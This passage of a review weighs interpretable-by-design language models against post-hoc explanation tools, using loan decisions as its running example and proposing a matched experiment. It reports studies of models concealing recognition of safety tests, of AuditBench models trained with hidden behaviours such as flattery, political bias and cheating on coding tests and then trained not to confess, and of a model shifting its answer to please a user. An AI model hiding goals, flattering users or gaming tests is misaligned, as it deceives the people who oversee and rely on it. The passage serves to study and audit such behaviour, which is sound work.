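A different explanation seems likely for the experiments that replaced hidden states. A copy tends to give the same answers as the subject, so it can predict the subject's output partly by working out what it would answer itself. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted vector from Qwen's copy, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which was still higher than the 54.1% that Llama achieved with the vector. Most of the copy's advantage therefore can't come from reading the vector.

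Even so, the result is just as useful to a buyer. A fine-tuned copy of the model being explained, or of a close relative, is a better and cheaper explainer than a larger, unrelated model. It also learns from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama's copy reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

### Does a model have access to itself that others lack?

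A model could appear to know its own internals when it is only guessing well from the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined three experiments with this in mind in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

In the first, Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences with labels derived from its own hidden states and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did much better than chance, but when the labels came from the main directions of variation in the hidden states, simple classifiers that saw only the input's initial word vectors did at least as well. In another version, the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations. When the researchers trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the most common label.

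The second experiment asked models whether they relied on stored knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France. A classifier given only word vectors for "France" and "Rome" again matched or beat the models.

In the third, Anthropic researchers injected a concept's vector into Claude's hidden state, and Claude sometimes detected the change. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection in this condition too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their activations.

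Other studies are also divided. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. This setting controls how random a model's output is. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites research on judgments about language in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model could then answer questions it had never seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The paper suggests a simpler mechanism than introspection, in which the model may have learned an association between prompt and word that also served for questions about its own output.

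*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations had a small advantage. Part of this advantage could come from private reasoning text that only the original model has seen. The Gemma 3 models don't write such text and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of any family.

### Explanations that follow the model's current behaviour

An experiment with outdated labels provides stronger evidence for access. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels based on the model's behaviour before this training. Because training also changes a model's behaviour, a model that had only memorized the labels would describe its old behaviour.

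To limit this drift, they minimized

$$-\log p(e \mid q) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p),$$

averaged over the training examples. The first term rewards the recorded explanation $e$ for question $q$. The second penalizes ordinary answers whose probabilities $p$ move away from the original model's probabilities $p_0$.

The test was possible because some drift remained. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63% on refusals of requests. Without the second term, the models described their old behaviour better than their new one.

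Guo and colleagues also altered hidden states at many points in the network. Changes that shifted the model's answer shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This result is directly relevant to Sarkar's fourth step, because the explanation drew on the same activations as the answer.

The training labels didn't have to come from the model being trained. When Qwen was trained on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which matched Qwen's own on only 53% of examples, it still described itself better than it described Llama. However, its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In a separate experiment, the effect disappeared once about 40% of the labels were randomly wrong.

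The ability also extended to newly learned behaviour. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them. It correctly described a hint's effect on 90.5% of these answers, and on 79.8% of its answers to nonsense questions it had never seen. A model that hadn't been taught the nonsense answers could predict these only at chance. But each model learned to explain only one type of cue on one type of task, so these results don't show that a model trained on hints could explain a loan decision.

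### Training the written reasoning to mention its influences

The explainers in both studies need someone to name the suspected influence first, so a bank that never asks about religion will never learn about its influence from them. Hase and Potts instead trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so that it would include the influence even when nobody asked about it specifically.

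Their method has four main steps:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Ask a second model to predict the answer without the cue, using only the original question, reasoning and answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state whether the cue influenced it, until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Train the first model to prefer the successful reasoning to the misleading version.

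In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last donut, asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the act was minor and answered "no". After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still answered "no", so the training made the user's influence on the answer visible but didn't remove it.

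On the sentence problems, the second model now caught 87% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The researchers combine the two rates in one score:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

With 3% false alarms, catching 12% would give a score of about 34%, and catching 87% would give about 92%. Even the best prompt, which described the test to the model, left Qwen3-235B 25 points behind the trained version. Larger models didn't start out better, but they gained more from training. On unfamiliar cues, the score rose from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B and from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B.

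The gains carried over to some new situations but not others.

| New situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Cues that the model never saw in training | G-mean of 81% for gpt-oss-120b |
| Three new datasets, including medical questions | Gains of 28 to 47 points for gpt-oss-20b |
| Cues against an answer, such as "incorrect" beside it | Rise from 53% to 57% for Qwen3-235B |
| Related questions with no cue | No transfer from training on cues |

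When Hase and Potts trained directly on related questions without cues, the second model's predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the predictions improved because the trained model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative.

This pattern suggests that the model learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than whatever influences it. A bank would therefore have to train the model on influences like the ones it worries about. A religious affiliation that counts against an applicant may be more like the cues on which training barely helped.

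A model trained this way counts as purpose-built because of its training objective, although it keeps an ordinary architecture and loses only one or two percentage points of accuracy. But the reward depends on the text and the model's behaviour, not on the steps of its computation, so two models that behave the same but compute their answers differently would get the same reward for the same text.

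### Translating hidden states into text

Some explainers describe hidden states directly, without asking the subject model anything. Activation oracles, for example, learn to answer questions about a hidden state, but their training needs examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement. They work at Anthropic and train two copies of the subject model together. The first turns a hidden state $h$ into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state and $\bar{h}$ is the average state, the score is

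$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The descriptions also contained signs that Claude represented some safety tests as tests without writing that they were. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude's text never mentioned a test.

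Edits to the descriptions provide some causal evidence. In one description of a planned rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and converted the difference back into a vector. Adding this vector to Claude's hidden state changed the rhyme about half the time.

But the descriptions often contain invented details. A description of a text on Korean history might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur over several tokens. An auditor could use repeated references to religion as a lead, but not as proof that religion affected the loan decision.

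A more serious problem, reported in the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, is that an autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well from false explanations. Both copies normally begin by learning from summaries that Claude writes about the original text. The post describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that was trained on deliberately false summaries from Claude instead. It scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though a judge rated 99.3% of its claims as untrue of the text. In the normal autoencoder, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reconstruction training.

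Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and describing the last word alone is enough to score 0.67. The experiment covered one small model and used a fifth of the usual training text. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but was more accurate. About 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were correct.

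### Which of these explanations suits a rejected applicant?

A rejected applicant can't judge a list of neurons, and a description full of invented details could mislead her. The general-purpose model's own answer is the easiest to read, and she can ask follow-up questions. But that ease worries Sarkar, who argues that a confident reason can discourage people from checking the decision. Much as he feared, the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study became far more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

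Sarkar proposes that a system asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. That suits an ordinary model whose explanations nobody has tested, but it would be too strict for one whose explanations have passed tests on the same kind of decision.

The explainers from Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues give plainer answers. For a loan application, one might write, "If the sentence about religion were removed, the decision would change to approve." An applicant can understand this, and the bank can check it by deleting the sentence and running the model again. If the bank already suspects a particular influence, it could run that check without the explainer. Trained reasoning of the kind Hase and Potts study would be more useful for finding influences that nobody has thought to check.

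These three studies scored explanations automatically, so they don't show whether applicants would understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. Li and colleagues advise against relying on a model's descriptions of itself in high-stakes cases without more rigorous tests, such as experiments on the model's internals or inputs.

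## What comparison would settle the question?

A decisive comparison would need matched models, strong tools for both, and tasks that don't depend on how either model works. The closest thing to a direct comparison of large models is the medical triage test, in which Basu and colleagues gave Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same prompt, generation settings and scoring rules. But the models themselves weren't matched, so it's unclear whether Steerling-8B's concepts or its weaker training caused its poor results. The B-cos models were properly matched, but they were small, and masking words may have skewed most of their tests.

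### Training two models that differ in one feature

To test a concept module like Guide Labs' on loan applications, researchers would train two models on the same text in the same order, with the same number and width of transformer layers, then tune both on the same applications. Only one model would have the concept module and its training losses. Madsen and colleagues have already trained pairs of small models much like this, but compared only their losses.

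Concept labels can make the comparison unfair, because Steerling-8B was trained on labels produced by other language models and an ordinary model is not. If the purpose-built model did better, the reason might be the labels rather than the design. The researchers should therefore let the post-hoc tools use the labels too, for example by training a probe for each concept on the ordinary model's hidden states. They should also include the compute used for labelling in the compute budget.

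### Equal compute and equal capability

The researchers should run the comparison twice, because the two versions can give opposite answers. Here is an invented example in which readers use explanations to predict each model's decisions:

| Model | Compute | Benchmark score | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | 1.0 | 60 | 76% |
| Ordinary, equal compute | 1.0 | 70 | 72% |
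| Ordinary, equal capability | 0.3 | 60 | 80% |

The purpose-built model beats an ordinary model by four points at equal compute, but it is also the weaker of the two, and its decisions may follow simpler rules. It loses by four points to an ordinary model that is equally weak.

The reversal could also go the other way. Very small models give the most misleading written explanations, so a weaker model may be harder to predict. A purpose-built model could then do worse than a general-purpose model at equal compute but better at equal capability.

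A comparison at equal compute is more useful to a bank with a fixed budget, but testing whether the design itself makes a model easier to explain requires a comparison at equal capability. The two comparisons differ greatly for weight-sparse models, which need far more compute than dense models of similar capability. At equal compute, a sparse model might be unable to do many of the tasks, so there would be no successful behavior to explain on them.

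The researchers can equalize capability by training a smaller ordinary model or a larger purpose-built one. Doing both would be best, since size itself may affect readability. They also need to check capability on the task itself, because models with the same average loss can have different strengths. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that largely the same tokens were hard for their sparse and dense models. That is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that two such models would be equally good at judging loans.

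### Which explanations to compare

Readers should see explanations from at least four set-ups:

- the purpose-built model with its own explanations
- the ordinary model with the best post-hoc tools
- the purpose-built model with the same tools
- each model with no explanation

The third set-up separates two possible benefits. If the tools work better on the purpose-built model than on the ordinary one, the redesign has made the model easier to explain. If the tools also match the model's own explanations, reading the built-in parts directly adds little. In their survey, Gao and colleagues also suggest checking purpose-built models with post-hoc tools, and they expect built-in structure to make those tools more faithful.

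Good candidates for explaining the ordinary model include neurons chosen with RelP, sparse autoencoders, concept probes and a fine-tuned copy that describes the model in words. All explanations should have the same format and similar length, because readers may otherwise respond to the presentation rather than the content.

Equal tuning effort matters as much as the choice of tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, and sparse autoencoders did far worse than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning. More than a year later, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the same kind of autoencoder but labelled its features using the tags people had attached to Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score but still trailed prompting.

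Part of this improvement may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 features that best matched a tag in each set of posts, whereas Wu and colleagues tested a list of 500 concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Even so, an evaluation of sparse autoencoders in 2025 would partly have measured the quality of their labels.

Researchers should give each side equal compute and expert time, let each team tune its method on a separate set of models, and freeze the methods before the final test. Ideally, each team would be made up of people who believe in its approach.

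### Controls that should fail

Three controls would show whether a good score means anything.

The first is a network with random weights. If a tool finds equally convincing concepts in it, those concepts probably reflect the tool's assumptions. The second is a nonsense task that neither model has learned, like the one that revealed the flaw in the pruning method for sparse models. A sound method should find no mechanism for it.

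The third is a fluent but empty explanation, such as "After considering the applicant's overall circumstances, the model reached a balanced decision." It should match the real explanations in length and tone but contain no information about the model. If readers predict decisions just as well with the empty text, the content of the real explanations isn't helping them. The researchers should also measure whether the empty text makes readers more confident.

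### Three outcomes that both models can be scored on

The main outcome would be how well readers predict the model's decisions. They would see an application, the decision and an explanation, and then predict the decision after a change to the application, such as a higher income or no mention of religion. The decision should change in about half the test cases, so that always answering "no change" scores about 50%.

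Readers could also predict what happens when someone switches off a part named in the explanation. The two models have different parts, but the effects can be compared as changes in the probability of "approve". If a reader predicts a rise from 40% to 55% and the true figure is 50%, the error is five percentage points. The researchers should use only parts with a substantial effect, or an explanation could score well by naming parts that do almost nothing.

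Another outcome to measure is whether an auditor can find a planted fault. To plant one, the researchers might add examples to both models' training data in which self-employed applicants from one religion are rejected more often. A model with a "religious affiliation" concept has an advantage if the fault involves religion, so people who haven't seen the concept list should choose the faults. Some models should have no planted fault, so that false alarms count against a method.

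The last outcome is whether the auditor can correct the fault without causing new ones. Measuring this requires both the share of faulty decisions fixed and the share of good decisions spoiled. Basu and colleagues' edits to Steerling-8B's concepts, for example, spoiled more detections than they fixed. Jørgensen and Hansen describe even successful feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. The researchers should also compare each correction with ordinary fine-tuning on corrected examples. If fine-tuning works as well, the explanation wasn't needed for the repair, though it may still have been needed to find the fault.

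### How many judgements and training runs?

Suppose readers predict one model's decisions correctly 70% of the time and the other's 75% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each group then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}250$$

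independent judgements. Telling 70% from 80% would take only about 290 per group, but telling 70% from 72% would take about 8,100.

These figures are for raw accuracy. If one model is easier to predict even without an explanation, the researchers have to compare the gains from explanations instead. Suppose readers score 60% on both models without explanations, and with them score 70% on one model and 75% on the other. Detecting the five-point difference in gains would take about 2,750 judgements in each of four groups, or 11,000 in total.

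The word "independent" is also demanding. Fifty answers from one volunteer are worth less than one answer each from fifty volunteers. In the same way, a thousand judgements about a single trained model say little about the design, because another training run could produce an equally accurate model that works differently (the Rashomon effect). If the researchers train $k$ models of each kind and collect $m$ judgements about each one, the effective number of judgements is

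$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements about the same trained model.

If readers' accuracy typically varies by 1.4 percentage points between training runs, $\rho$ is about 0.001, and five runs with 333 judgements each are enough to match 1,250 independent judgements. If it varies by 4.5 points, $\rho$ is about 0.01, and five runs are equivalent to at most 500 independent judgements, however many readers take part. In that case, twenty runs with 165 judgements each would be enough to reach 1,250. A pilot study should therefore measure the variation between runs before anyone recruits readers.

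Training 20 small models of each kind would be feasible. Twenty purpose-built models, 20 ordinary models trained with equal compute and 20 smaller ordinary models with equal capability would together use at most a quarter of the compute that went into Steerling-8B, if each used no more than the largest amount of compute per model in Guide Labs' scaling study.

### Benchmarks for circuits and variables

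Existing benchmarks could supply parts of this experiment. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for finding a model's circuits and the variables it computes. Its tasks include arithmetic, school science questions and identifying who received an object in a sentence.

For circuits, each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then measures faithfulness $f$ for circuits that contain a growing share $k$ of the connections. One of its two scores is

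$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all circuit sizes. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7.

By this measure, the easier tasks are nearly solved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.01 to 0.03 on the task about recipients. One successful submission discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. On the harder science questions, the best score was still 0.18. Arora and colleagues (2026) reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

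However, a low score doesn't mean a person could read the circuit. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range, so a method could fail on all of them and still score below 0.02. The measure also counts connections as a share of the model's total, which makes it hard to compare a sparse model with a dense one.

A better test of whether a circuit is correct uses a network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained such a network, following the earlier InterpBench project, and checked how well each method ranked true connections above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, although it came close to perfect faithfulness on ordinary models. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately scored only 0.28, possibly because the researchers could run it on only a few examples and because connections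 can matter in combination. The benchmark contains only one such network, and a circuit that researchers train into a network may differ from one that develops in normal training.

In the other half of the benchmark, researchers look for variables inthe model. In $17 + 25$, for example, a model might compute a variable for "carry the one". The researchers take the part of the model thought to hold this variable and replace its value with the one from $30 + 47$, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

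The strongest original method learned directions in the hidden state from examples of such swaps. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single entries of the hidden state. In the 2025 contest, two methods that were more flexible improved the results for facts about cities. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy for a city's continent rose from 75% to 84%. Only one of them was tested on the carry variable, where it brought no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain, so the random network would be a useful control.

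The public rankings accept new methods but use a fixed set of ordinary models, so nobody can enter a purpose-built one. Researchers could run the tasks on other models themselves, but only if those models can solve them. GPT-2 Small gets none of the addition problems right, and OpenAI trained its sparse models only on Python code.

### AxBench and the difference between detecting and using a concept

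AxBench measures whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model towards it. It uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the response expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

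| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The word counter detects concepts almost as well as the best methods without using the model's internals, so a high detection score is poor evidence that a method has explained the model. Similarly, the linear probe is excellent at detecting concepts but almost useless for steering.

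AxBench can generate test data for any list of concepts, so researchers could extend it to a purpose-built model. Its existing results can't be compared with Steerling-8B's, though, because Guide Labs' steering tests used different concepts, prompts and scoring. The benchmark also measures control more than explanation. Prompting, for example, gets the best steering scores but reveals nothing about the model's internals.

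### Audits of models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a closer precedent for the planted-fault test. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

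The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write varied openings for documents, which the audited model then continued.

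That tool needs no access to the model's internals. Tools that do need it on average raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest versions to audit, but they made the auditor slightly worse on versions trained more strongly against confessing.

Sparse autoencoders helped in a few cases. For a version that was sceptical of AI regulation, they increased the number of successful investigations from one to eight out of 16. But the researchers had used this version when developing their tools, and two tools that needed no internal access succeeded 15 times. In another case, the autoencoder found features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the auditor then asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might make better use of such evidence.

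These results are a reason to test explanations by what an auditor achieves with them, because a tool can reveal the right clue and still not help. They also suggest that a purpose-built model's explanations would have to outperform cleverly designed questions as well as post-hoc tools.

AuditBench has no results for purpose-built models. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and procedure and also planted the behaviours in Qwen 3 14B, so others could try planting them in a purpose-built model. They would need to add versions with no planted behaviour, since the current benchmark can't properly measure false alarms. They should also plant the behaviours during the original training, because Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces, and it might also train a concept-based model to bypass its named concepts.

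Human auditors are harder to reuse. In an earlier exercise that the AuditBench paper cites, three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but nobody on those teams could take the test again.

### Which results would favour each side?

The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters, such as five percentage points, and which outcome comes first. Assuming that the real explanations beat the empty ones, the main possibilities are:

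| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Purpose-built model's own explanations win at equal compute and at equal capability | Purpose-built models explain their predictions better |
| They win only at equal capability | The design works, but its cost cancels the benefit for most buyers |
| They win only at equal compute | The purpose-built model was easier to explain because it was weaker |
| Tools on the ordinary model do as well or better both times | General-purpose models are the better choice |
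| Tools do better on the purpose-built model than on the ordinary one, and match its own explanations | The redesign helps, but the built-in explanation isn't needed |

A small study can easily miss a real difference between the models, so failing to find one isn't enough to show that they perform equally well. If readers are right 70% of the time with both models, showing that the gap is smaller than five percentage points takes about 1,440 independent judgements per group.

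Different models could also do better on different outcomes, so the better choice would depend on who needs the explanation. For example, named concepts might help an auditor find a planted fault without helping a rejected applicant predict what would change the decision.

### Objections that would survive

The hardest objection to answer is that results from the experiment above may not hold for larger models. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, and the experiment would use much smaller ones. Repeating it at three or four sizes would reveal a trend, but we would still have to assume that the trend continues. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and accept that some of this behaviour may have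 no simple description. If so, both kinds of model could do well in the experiment and fail at the size a bank wants to use.

A result for one design also wouldn't answer the question for others. Even if a model with a concept module did worse than a matched ordinary model, a weight-sparse or B-cos model might still do better than its own match, so each design would need a separate comparison.

Planted faults are another weak point, because the researchers know what they planted and can describe it in a sentence, while a real bias may come from many small influences that no single explanation captures. Finding planted faults would show that a method can find problems of that kind, but not how many other problems it misses.

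Finally, tools improve, so supporters of general-purpose models could always argue that a later tool would have won, and the history of AxBench gives them some reason to. The researchers could partly answer this objection by releasing all the trained models and keeping some test questions private, so that others could test new tools later without having tuned them to the answers.
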